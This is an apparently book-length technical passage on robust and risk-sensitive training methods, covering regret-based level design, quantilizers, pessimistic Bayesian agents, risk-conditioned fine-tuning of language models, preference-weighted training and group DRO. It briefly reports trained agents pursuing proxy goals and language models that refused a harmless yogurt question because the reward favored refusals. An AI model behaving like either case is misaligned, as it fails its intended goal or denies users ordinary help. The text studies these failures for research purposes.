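ε sets very different standards in the two theorems. The mouse that runs to the corner is within 0.001 of the best average return, but its worst regret may be close to 1. Reaching a worst regret of 0.001 is far harder than reaching an average loss of 0.001, and the theorem doesn't show that any training method can do it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy is within ε of the best under every distribution only if its worst regret is at most ε. The regret objective is thus another way of stating the robustness the developer wants. If the adversary finds only levels within η of the largest regret, the guarantee weakens to ε + η.

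The developer does not need to know the proxy goal or which levels reveal it, but must be able to train in those levels once the adversary finds them. The reward must be correct in those levels, and deployment must stay within the set of levels that the adversary can search. If the reward does not penalize entering a forbidden zone, driving through it causes no measured regret, so the adversary is not rewarded for finding it.

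### When the level is hidden

The zero in step 1 depends on the policy seeing the level. In the hazard table, the robot can't see where the hazard is, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 4.58. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by adding a term g to the bound, so the shortfall is at most ε + g. The term g is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest regret achievable on the actual deployment distribution.

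Suppose the hazard is always on A at deployment. Taking B would have no regret, so g is 4.58, and the theorem guarantees a return of at least 6 − 4.58, or about 1.42. The regret mix's return equals this bound, so the bound can't be improved in this example.

A large g can also let the system perform worse than it could. Suppose the robot works in two districts and can see hazards only in the second. Its worst regret is 4.58 because of the first district, so a policy that needlessly loses 4 in the second is still optimal by the minimax criterion. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that would first minimise the largest regret, then reduce the remaining regrets without raising it.

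### How close regret training comes to the theorem

To train for low regret, a developer needs a way to find levels in which the current policy does badly. Dennis and colleagues proposed one in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). An adversary keeps changing the training levels to maximise the agent's regret, while the agent trains on those levels.

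Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two later versions of this idea in three simulated mazes. The first was the maze with the cheese in the corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse with the wrong goal would keep collecting keys it couldn't use.

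The standard method, domain randomisation, drew levels from a fixed distribution. The first regret method, PLR, drew from the same distribution but kept a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained only on those. The second, ACCEL, also created new levels by making small edits to stored ones. The experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each policy on distinguishing levels.

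Domain randomisation misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. All the regret methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with a program that calculated the highest possible return in each level, was robust at every positive share tested in all three mazes.

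A developer would rarely have such a program. The practical alternative was to estimate the best possible return in a level as the highest the agent had achieved there. In the key maze, an agent seldom opened the three scarce chests by chance. This kept the estimate low, and therefore the estimated regret too, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The theorem assumes that the adversary uses the true regret, and this experiment shows that a biased estimate can eliminate the advantage.

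The adversary also has to encounter a distinguishing level before it can use one. When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, the main versions of both methods failed. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere still succeeded, but the person who wrote its editing rule had already allowed for cheese outside the corner.

Regret training took about twice as long per run, mainly because the adversary needs extra episodes to evaluate levels. The extra time alone doesn't seem to explain regret training's lead, because domain randomisation did not catch up at the lowest shares in the dish maze even with 1,500 million steps, compared with 200 million for most of the regret methods.

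However, the size of the advantage depends on the set-up. In the main experiment with the dish, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which slightly favoured the proxy. When the input encoded each position once, every method, including domain randomisation, was somewhat robust.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that minimised the agent's return instead of maximising its regret. For most training distributions, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner mazes. The mouse learned almost nothing from these mazes and failed even in ordinary levels. Like the flood, an unsolvable maze gives every policy a worst-case return of zero, so a mouse that never moves counts as optimal.

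### Costs that never appear in the reward

Regret training can't protect against harm that the reward doesn't reflect. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer for this situation in work that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The motivating example is a system that trades shares for profit regardless of whether it causes a market crash.

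A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution p₀ over actions, such as how often people take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the best fraction q of p₀'s probability mass. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them.

Let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative, and let p(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Then

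Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p₀(a)c(a).

The bound follows because restricting p₀ to a fraction q and rescaling it multiplies the probability of any action, and therefore its contribution to the expected cost, by at most 1/q. This holds for every cost function, so the developer does not need to know the cost. If people take some ruinous action once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000, while a system that maximises utility might take it every time.

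Taylor also shows that no other rule with the same protection has a higher expected utility.

1. Suppose a rule takes some action more than 1/q times as often as p₀ does. If the whole hidden cost lies on that action, the rule breaks the bound. Any rule that satisfies the bound for every cost must therefore keep p(a) ≤ p₀(a)/q.
2. Under these caps, the way to get the highest expected utility is to fill the cap of the best action, then that of the next best, until the probabilities sum to one. That is the quantilizer.

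CVaR has the same caps, and its adversary gives each outcome as much probability as its cap allows, starting with the worst. A limit on KL divergence, like the penalty in preference fine-tuning, does not give the same protection. A model that takes the one-in-a-million action 10% of the time, and otherwise follows p₀, has a KL divergence of only about 1.06 from p₀. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a divergence as high as 4.6, yet it takes that action at most a thousandth as often.

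### How safe the reference has to be

The quantilizer's bound scales with the cost of the reference behaviour. Suppose human drivers take route A on 10% of trips, B on 60% and C on 30%, and that A passes a school, which adds a cost of 10 that nobody recorded. The drivers' average return is 5.8 and their average hidden cost is 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 takes A half the time and B half the time. Its return is 6.5, but its hidden cost is 5, the maximum the bound allows.

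| Rule | Recorded return | Hidden cost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers | 5.8 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 6.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Maximiser, always A | 7 | 10 | −3 |

The quantilizer does much better than the maximiser but worse than the drivers it started from. It is useful only when the gain in recorded return exceeds the possible increase in hidden cost. A developer who can't estimate the drivers' hidden cost can't check whether it does.

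The essay *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect that cost to be low. A teacher may leave some failures out of a reward function, but will probably include the mistakes they often make. This is plausible for harm that drivers would notice, but less so for slow or distant harm, which people can cause every day without recording it. A new hazard weakens the argument further, because a route that was safe when the developer collected p₀ may be dangerous now.

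MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. To see the problem with repetition, suppose the robot applies q = 0.1 separately to each of 20 decisions. A particular sequence of actions may then be up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under p₀. If the total harm is just the sum of the harms from separate actions, its expected value is still at most ten times that under p₀. But some harm comes only from combinations of actions. The robot could block all the exits by leaving a crate at every door, even though one crate beside a door is harmless.

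The robot could instead quantilize over whole plans, which restores the factor of ten. But this makes the search much weaker, because a plan in the best tenth of all 20-step plans may contain many mediocre steps.

The other limit arises when ordinary actions do considerable hidden harm that equally large benefits usually offset. A quantilizer may then increase the harm without keeping the benefits.

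### An agent that avoids what has never happened

Quantilizers limit how much more often a system causes harm than people do. Cohen and Hutter aim for a system that probably never causes a new kind of disaster, even one its designers can't describe. They object that the usual robust methods assume approximately known transition probabilities in every state, which the system could learn only by entering the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

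Their agent is theoretical. It begins with a countable list of models of the world, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. These models are its ambiguity set, and a β closer to 1 makes the set larger and the agent more pessimistic.

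Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can let a mentor choose the action. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs, then uses them to estimate the mentor's return. The mentor acts if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if the agent's best worst-case return is zero.

Let E be an event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that

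Pr(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

Here μ_E is a model that matches the true world μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is its prior weight. They write this weight as c_E · w(μ), where c_E is the ratio of the two priors. The proof is as follows.

1. Until E happens, μ_E and μ make identical predictions. Observations therefore change both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays at c_E.
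2. The true model rarely loses much weight. The inverse of its weight behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, so the chance that the weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.
3. Setting k = w(μ_E)/(1 − β) shows that, with at least the stated probability, the weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β. The agent then can't leave μ_E out, because the models it leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β.
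4. With μ_E in the set, any policy that causes E at the next step has a worst-case return of zero. The agent takes a different action if some policy has a positive worst case, and otherwise the mentor acts.

The agent therefore treats every new event as possibly ruinous, although it can't tell which ones are. The protection comes from a prediction made beforehand, so nobody has to notice the catastrophe when it happens.

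The agent's expected return also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold only in the long run, and Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general.

### The price of pessimism

A developer doesn't know which β is high enough. If μ_E has a prior weight of 10⁻⁵, a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee, and reducing the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. The weights of all models sum to one, so if a million different disasters are equally plausible, each has a weight of at most 10⁻⁶. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true model gains weight. This helps, but it leaves c_E unchanged, and the developer can't calculate c_E without being able to describe E.

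The theorem also assumes that the list of models contains the true world and that every reward is above some positive minimum. It covers only events that a program can recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. The agent is impossible to run in practice with a list broad enough to make these assumptions safe, and Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only with very simple models.

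The mentor is a less obvious weak point, because the guarantee allows E to happen when the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails with a fair coin, and heads gives more reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is. An observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices are biased, which would be unlikely to happen if the mentor acted alone. Yet the theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't take the step that completes this event, so the mentor must usually take it, from a position that the agent helped to create. A developer therefore has to trust the mentor even in positions that it wouldn't reach alone.

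An unnoticed mistake by the mentor can remove the protection altogether. If the mentor damages the buried cable once and the recorded reward stays positive, this refutes the model that predicted zero reward after such damage. The theorem then doesn't rule out the agent damaging the cable again.

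## Training one model for a range of risk preferences

A developer often knows what kind of risk matters before knowing how much of it users will accept. The delivery robot may carry parcels for one customer and blood samples for another, and the first customer can tolerate more bad trips. Suppose the robot's objective is CVaR at level α, the average score over the worst fraction α of trips. Route A then scores 10 − 3/α for any α of at least 0.1, and route B always scores 6, so A is better above α = 0.75 and B is better below it. A robot trained at one level learns only one route, so it takes the wrong route for every customer whose α is on the other side of 0.75.

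The alternative is to train one robot that receives α as an input and to maximise

E over α of [ CVaR at level α of the return, when the robot receives α ].

If the robot can behave differently at each level, changing its behaviour at 0.9 doesn't affect its score at 0.1, so no compromise between levels is needed. Maximising the average then produces the best policy at every level that has a positive probability in training, whatever those probabilities are. The developer runs training once, stores one model, and lets whoever deploys it choose α.

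### A language model with an adjustable risk level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* describes such a model for preference fine-tuning. The family of risk measures is CVaR at levels between a minimum and a maximum. For each prompt x and level α, the quantity of interest is the reward of a response y minus the KL penalty,

G = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x, α) / π₀(y | x) ),

and training maximises the CVaR of G, averaged over prompts and levels. Each training step works as follows.

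1. The procedure draws eight prompts and gives each one a level, chosen uniformly from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. The model writes 32 responses to each prompt at the assigned level.
3. A small second network predicts a threshold η. Its update raises η when fewer than a share α of the responses fall below it and lowers η when more do, so η settles near the α-quantile.
4. Each response gets the score η − max(η − G, 0)/α, and the model shifts probability towards responses with higher scores, after a correction for the KL penalty.

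All responses above the threshold get the same score, so training does not reward making a good response better. Below the threshold, a smaller α makes each shortfall count for more. At α = 0.1, only about three of the 32 responses fall below the threshold, so the most cautious settings are the noisiest to train.

The tail consists of responses to a single prompt, as in the game that Horwitz and colleagues studied, so rare prompts get no extra weight at any setting.

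The researchers tried three ways of giving α to the model. One states its value in the prompt. The other two freeze the original parameters and learn five sets of small corrections, either to the final layer or to the attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different words. A small network turns α into five weights that sum to one, and the model adds the weighted sum of the corrections. Both kinds of correction worked better than the prompt alone. The attention version did slightly better and added only about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time.

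The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested it at risk levels not used in training. The table gives the average safety score over the worst fraction α of 64 responses per prompt, where higher scores are safer.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Trained only at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
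| A separate model for each tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Interpolation between two fixed-level models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The conditioned model comes within 0.04 of the separate models at every risk level, which supports the claim that one model can replace many. But the model trained only at 0.1, the most cautious level, comes within 0.06 of the conditioned model, and both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations across training runs, which are about 0.2. On this task, a developer could have trained only at the most cautious level and not needed the adjustment. The results for toxic language look the same.

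Only the third task, writing positive film reviews, shows a clear trade-off. At α = 0.8, the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79. These figures may be unreliable, because two averages reported for the model trained at 0.9 are inconsistent. It reportedly averages 0.29 over its worst fifth of responses and 0.89 over its worst four-fifths. The scores are probabilities, so even if every response outside the worst fifth scored 1, the second average would be only (0.2 × 0.29 + 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.82.

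Conditioning did slightly better when a separate language model judged the comparisons. On the safety task at α = 0.2, the model trained at 0.1 won only 41.5% of its comparisons with the conditioned model. On the other two tasks, the best fixed-level model won between 48% and 51%.

### Levels between the trained ones

Interpolation gave poor results because averaging two models can leave a balanced response unlikely when neither model favors it. Suppose a prompt has a safe, a balanced and an unsafe response. A cautious model gives them probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and a bold model gives them 1%, 1% and 98%. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities and rescaling gives the balanced response a probability of only about 5%, while the safe and unsafe responses get about 48% each. A user who asks for moderate caution would then get an unsafe response about half the time. Training directly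 at intermediate levels can make the balanced response likely.

For the conditioned model, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* gives a bound on the loss at untrained levels. Let V(α) be the model's score at level α and V*(α) the best achievable score. Assume that neither changes by more than L times the change in α, that neighbouring training levels are at most h apart, and that the model is within ε of the best at each of them. Then for any α in the trained interval,

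V*(α) − V(α) ≤ ε + 2Lh.

This follows from comparing α with the nearest training level. The best score and the model's score each change by at most Lh between the two levels, and the model's score is within ε of the best at the training level.

The assumption about L is strong. Route A's score rises from −20 at α = 0.1 to 0 at α = 0.3, most steeply at the start, where the rate is 300 per unit of α. With L = 300 and training levels 0.2 apart, 2Lh is 120, four times the difference between A's best and worst outcomes. The convergence theorem for the training procedure guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement, so it puts no limit on ε.

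### Which settings to train on

If a model can't serve every setting well, the probabilities of the settings in training determine which users get the worse service. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, let an adversary choose those probabilities. Their settings are weights on goals, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. For weights w, the model's score is

J_w(π) = w₁J₁(π) + … + w_M J_M(π),

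where J_m is the expected reward for goal m.

The weights w change the reward, but the objective is still its average. A risk level instead changes how much bad outcomes count for a given reward. An assistant set to 100% harmless could therefore accept a rare terrible response in return for slightly more harmless responses everywhere else.

Lee and colleagues maximise the lowest average score over a set 𝒫 of distributions of preferences:

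max over π of ( min over p in 𝒫 of E[J_w(π)] ), with w drawn from p.

They prove that a model π* within ε of the best for every preference w is also within ε of the best for this objective. Being within ε of the best at w means scoring at least V*(w) − ε, where V*(w) is the best score any model can achieve at w.

1. For any other model π and any w, J_w(π) ≤ V*(w) ≤ J_w(π*) + ε.
2. Averaging over any distribution p preserves the inequality, so the average score of π is at most that of π* plus ε.
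3. This holds for every p in 𝒫. The lowest average of π is therefore at most the lowest average of π* plus ε.
4. Since π could be any model, including the minimax one, π* is within ε of the minimax value.

Step 2 also shows that π* is within ε of the best average under any fixed distribution. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer the worst case to the average.

That reason comes from a second result, which assumes that no such π* is available. Suppose 90% of the preferences in training are easy to serve and 10% are hard, and the developer must choose between two models.

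| Model | Score on easy preferences | Score on hard preferences | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lopsided | 7 | 3 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Even | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 |

The lopsided model has a higher average score than the even one but a lower worst-case score. In general, if the lopsided model scores Δ higher than the even one on easy preferences and Δ lower on hard ones, and a share q of preferences is hard, its average is higher by (1 − 2q)Δ, which is positive whenever q is below one half. A model with enough capacity could condition on the preference and score 7 on the easy ones and 4 on the hard ones, so training for either objective would select it.

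A minimax model may not perform well for every preference, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one response scores 2 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, and another scores 0 and 2. At equal weights both responses score 1, so no model can have a worst-case score above 1. A model that ignores the user's weights and picks a response by coin toss averages 1 at every setting, so it maximises the worst-case score. But a user who cares about only one goal could have had 2. Minimising the largest regret would rule this model out.

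### Training against an adversary that picks preferences

MAESTRO, a method by Lee and colleagues, draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution and writes them into the prompt. The weights sum to one, and the distribution's parameters determine whether the draws tend to balance the goals or favor a single one. In each round, an adversary tests the model on eight prompts with random weights and adjusts the parameters to make low-scoring weights more likely. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution. The adversary ranks rewards within each batch so that a goal with numerically large rewards doesn't dominate. Lee and colleagues describe the adversary's update as a heuristic, not an unbiased gradient of the minimax objective.

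They trained LLaMA-2-7B to balance harmlessness or humour against helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lowest score over the eleven weightings they tested was 0.76, against 0.41 for the best rival method, which merges separately trained models. The average score was also higher, at 1.32 against 1.12. For humour and helpfulness, the lowest score was 1.08, against 0.67. Training took about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 to train a separate model for each weighting.

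These comparisons vary much more than the adversary. A cleaner test compared the adversary with three fixed distributions of weights, using the same model. Of the three, a distribution concentrated in the middle did best on the harmlessness and helpfulness pair but worst on the humour and helpfulness pair. The adversarial version matched or beat all three on both pairs, and its advantage was modest on the first and substantial on the second. This supports using an adversary when the developer can't tell in advance which settings will be hard.

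On a summarisation task, where brevity and faithfulness hardly conflict, MAESTRO's lowest score was below that of three of the four methods it was compared with. An adversary can't improve anything by moving between preferences that call for nearly the same response.

Errors in the reward also carry over to the settings. With a high weight on harmlessness, models trained on another dataset refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt, because the reward model rewarded refusals.

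### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning postpones the choice of risk level in another way. Instead of the expected return from taking action a in state s, the system learns the whole distribution of returns, Z(s, a). It trains Z to satisfy

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(S′, a′) in distribution,

where R is the immediate reward, S′ the next state and a′ the next action. An operator can then choose α at deployment and take the action whose worst fraction α of returns has the highest average. Nothing needs retraining, and the same learned distribution also yields the mean, the variance and other risk measures.

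But Z describes what happens if the system takes a now and then follows the policy used in training, which in the standard method chooses the action a′ with the highest mean. Suppose the robot can take route C straight from the depot, or drive to a junction where it chooses between A and B. The training policy takes A at the junction because A has the higher mean, so the stored distribution for driving there is A's. At the 10% level, driving to the junction therefore scores −20 and C scores 2, so the robot takes C. The best plan is to drive to the junction and take B, which scores 6. A more accurate Z would not help, because the error comes from the assumed future behaviour.

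Using the operator's risk level to choose a′ in training would solve this example, but the system would then have to learn a separate distribution for each level. Even this approach is not enough to optimize the CVaR of the total return, because the best later action can depend on the reward collected so far.

Operators also need a way to set α while the robot moves. Some navigation systems lower it near obstacles, which fails when the danger is a current that the sensors can't see. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, therefore treat the risk weighting itself as uncertain. They describe the return by K quantiles, from worst to best, and score an action by

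Q_w(s, a) = w₁Z₁(s, a) + … + w_K Z_K(s, a),

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Equal weights give approximately the mean, while CVaR puts all the weight on the lowest quantiles.

During training, the system draws new random weights at each decision and takes the action that scores highest under them, apart from occasional random actions. It does the same when choosing a′. The weights gradually become equal, so training ends close to the risk-neutral method. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the random weights leave no lasting error in the mean values. The finite number of quantiles does leave an error, of at most γ/(K(1 − γ)) times the largest possible range of returns. At a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is smaller than the range itself only if K exceeds 99. Because training converges towards risk-neutral behaviour, the theorem doesn't remove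 the problem at the junction.

At deployment, the system takes the action with the best score under the least favourable weights in an ambiguity set. If the set is the same in every state, this amounts to choosing one cautious risk measure. For example, with ten quantiles and no weight above 0.2, the worst weighting of route A puts 0.2 on −20 and 0.8 on 10. The result is 4, which equals A's CVaR at the 50% level. The developer has to pick the size of the set instead of α, and that size determines how cautious the system is, as α did.

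Zhang and colleagues report fewer collisions and more completed journeys across several simulated environments and vehicle types. In one example, a boat had to avoid obstacles and hidden vortices. Their system reached its goal under most of the risk weightings tested, while the standard method consistently crashed or left the permitted area. Since both systems faced a range of weightings in that example, the gain may come from more varied training experience rather than from the worst-case choice at deployment.

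### Training on one risk measure and judging by another

So far, the model has trained at each setting on the same risk it is meant to reduce in use. At α = 0.1, for example, it trains on CVaR at 0.1, which may not be the best way to lower that risk. Tyo and Lipton (2023), in *Meta-Learning Mini-Batch Risk Functionals*, trained image classifiers on batches of 100 examples with a procedure that learns how to weight the losses in each batch. The procedure sorts the losses from highest to lowest, takes a weighted average, and updates a copy of the classifier for five steps. It then measures the target risk on validation data and adjusts the loss weights to reduce that risk.

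When the target was the average loss on the worst 10% of examples, the results were:

| Training method | Loss on the worst 10% | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 2.30 | 91% |
| Worst 10% of each batch | 1.92 | 68% |
| Average loss, then worst 10% of each batch | 1.77 | 79% |
| Learned weights | 1.72 | 85% |

The learned weights were nearly equal early in training and then moved smoothly towards the highest losses. Even at the end, they put the most weight on the single highest loss, whereas CVaR weights the worst tenth equally. Training directly on CVaR does badly partly because the worst tenth of a small batch is a biased sample of the worst tenth of the data. With one example per batch, CVaR is the average loss. A classifier that has learned little also gains less from the hardest examples alone, which may be why starting with the average loss helps.

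Tyo and Lipton's method had the lowest risk for only two of the six targets, though they describe it as the best or competitive for all of them. It did worse than training on the average loss when the target was a variance penalty or a measure that gives extra weight to extreme losses. The method also requires the target during training. A developer of a risk-conditioned model could still use the idea by learning a separate weighting for each setting.

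### Behaviour that no setting reaches

The bound for the language model applies only within the trained interval. Energy planners sometimes use values of α as low as 0.01, but the lowest value used in training was 0.1, and a batch of 32 responses would usually contain none from the worst 1%. The network that turns α into weights can take 0.01 as an input, but training did not test how the model behaves at that value.

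Some hazards cannot be handled by any value of α. As the robot's α rises from 0 to 1, it takes route B and then, above 0.75, route A. It never takes route C, because C's score is never above 5. If hazards then appear on both A and B, changing α does not help, and the robot lacks route C just as it would with a source library that omitted it. A wide range of risk levels may produce very few different routes.

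Settings expressed in words may generalise better to new goals. Lee and colleagues took a model trained to balance harmlessness against helpfulness and changed only the prompt, asking it to balance humour against helpfulness instead. Its responses covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's under the same prompts. However, the model had already trained on helpfulness, and the developer still had to know the new goal to describe it.

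Limited capacity is harder to judge from these experiments. The language model's safety score at α = 0.2 fell from 8.54 to 7.34 when it had one set of corrections instead of five. But a single set always gets a weight of one, so that model could not respond to α, and it had only a fifth as many trainable parameters. Going from 5 sets to 16 raised the score by 0.03, and 32 sets did slightly worse than 5. Five sets therefore seem enough when the model is conditioned on one number between 0.1 and 0.9. A model with many goals has far more combinations to learn, and some researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning train a population of policies instead because they expect a single conditioned policy to scale poorly.

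## Adding caution after training compared with building it in

A risk-conditioned model lets users choose their level of caution after training, but the developer still has to train it for every level. A simpler plan is to train for average loss alone and add caution to the finished model. This works only if average-loss training gives the model what it needs to be made cautious later. Using a robust objective from the start is worthwhile only if it produces a different model.

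### Robust objectives that rank models by average error

In classification, a worst-case objective can rank models in the same order as their average error. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proved this for an adversary that may reweight the training examples within a fixed f-divergence. An f-divergence, such as KL divergence, measures the difference between distributions q and p as the average of f(q/p) under p, where f is convex and f(1) = 0.

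The argument is simplest for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

1. The adversary gains only by moving probability from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones.
2. Because f is convex, the cheapest way to do this is to scale up all the errors by one factor and scale down everything else by another.
3. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the average error and the size of the ambiguity set. It rises with the average error until it reaches 100%.

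With a KL limit of 0.5, for example, an average error of 5% gives a worst-case error of about 38%, and an average error of 10% gives one of about 50%. A developer who picks the model with the lower worst-case error also picks the one with the lower average error.

Developers normally train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that the problem remains if the model can represent any function and the developer knows the true training distribution. One of the robust solutions then predicts each input's most common label, just as the best classifier for the training distribution does. To see why, suppose that 70% of the images of a certain kind show cats, the rest show dogs, and a robust model labels them all as dogs. The cats then have the larger loss, so the adversary increases their weight relative to the dogs. With those weights,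 the model would have a lower loss if it answered "cat".

For limited models and finite data, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result for binary classification. Any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary average-loss training with a steeper loss. With a KL set, the adversary weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/γ), where γ depends on the size of the set. If γ is 1 and the loss is logistic, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is positive for a correct answer and larger for a more confident one, then the steeper loss is 1 + e^(−m). For a confident error with m = −5, the loss rises from about 5 to about 149, so one mislabelled image can change the model a lot. A steeper loss can change a limited model's predictions, but it mainly makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

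All three results depend on an adversary that can reweight every example separately. They no longer hold if it can change only the proportions of whole groups. Suppose that 90% of examples belong to a large group and 10% to a small one. One classifier errs on 5% of the large group and 50% of the small one, so its average error is 9.5%. Another errs on 12% of both, so its average error is higher but its worst-group error is much lower.

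Hu and colleagues compared both kinds of adversary with ERM, using linear models. On the Adult dataset, ERM had an average error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4% when the class proportions could shift. Reweighting examples separately gave 15.4% and 30.4%, while reweighting whole classes gave 18.7% and 19.1%. The group adversary lowered the worst-case error in 11 of the 12 comparisons and raised the average error in 11. A developer who can name the groups therefore gets real protection, but usually loses some average accuracy.

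### Models that fit every training example

Large neural networks can make even the group adversary ineffective. Group DRO minimises the average loss of the worst group, but a network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group. The network is then close to optimal on both the group DRO and ERM training objectives, even if it does badly on new examples from one group.

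Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this problem on three datasets with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and only 1,387 of 162,770 faces belong to blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

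| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | not given |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | not given |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, the models fitted nearly all the training data, and group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. Penalising large weights strongly or stopping training early kept the models from fitting all the training data. Models trained with ERM then lost accuracy on the rare groups, while those trained with group DRO kept it. Regularisation alone made ERM worse on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the benefit came from combining regularisation with the robust objective.

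Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) give a theoretical explanation in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In the earlier example of fitting y = bx to data from y = x², reweighting the two inputs moved b from 1.31 to 1.97. But a model of the form y = bx + cx² fits both inputs exactly with b = 0 and c = 1, whatever their weights.

If a model has more parameters than training examples, many parameter settings fit the examples perfectly. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for linear models with squared error, the weights on the training examples do not affect which of these settings training reaches, as long as no training input is a linear combination of the others.

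1. Each step of gradient descent moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The example weights affect only the size of each term.
2. The total change from the starting point is therefore also a weighted sum of the training inputs.
3. Exactly one point that training can reach in this way fits every example. Any reweighting that brings the training error to zero must end there, even if the weights change along the way.

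For instance, suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and −1. The parameters (1, −1, 0) and (0, −2, 1) both fit perfectly. Training that starts from zero ends at (1, −1, 0), no matter how heavily it weights the second example.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks trained on squared error, if the weight of each example settles at a positive value. They also prove a version for linear classifiers with the logistic loss. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the training error of a very wide regularised network stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant multiple of √ε. In a small test with six images of digits, ERM and two reweighting methods reached the same linear model under a weak penalty but different ones under a penalty 100 times as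 strong.

The theorems apply only to linear or extremely wide models trained for a very long time, so they do not settle what happens in an ordinary network. The 17-point gain on Waterbirds suggests that the objective can matter even when both models classify every training image correctly. Zhai and colleagues also point to some losses for which the weights do affect the final model.

Removing examples can succeed where reweighting them fails, because the final model depends on which examples are in the training set. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making a model larger could increase its error on minority groups even as its average error fell. Giving the minority more weight did not fix this, but discarding part of the majority did, though it left less data to train on.

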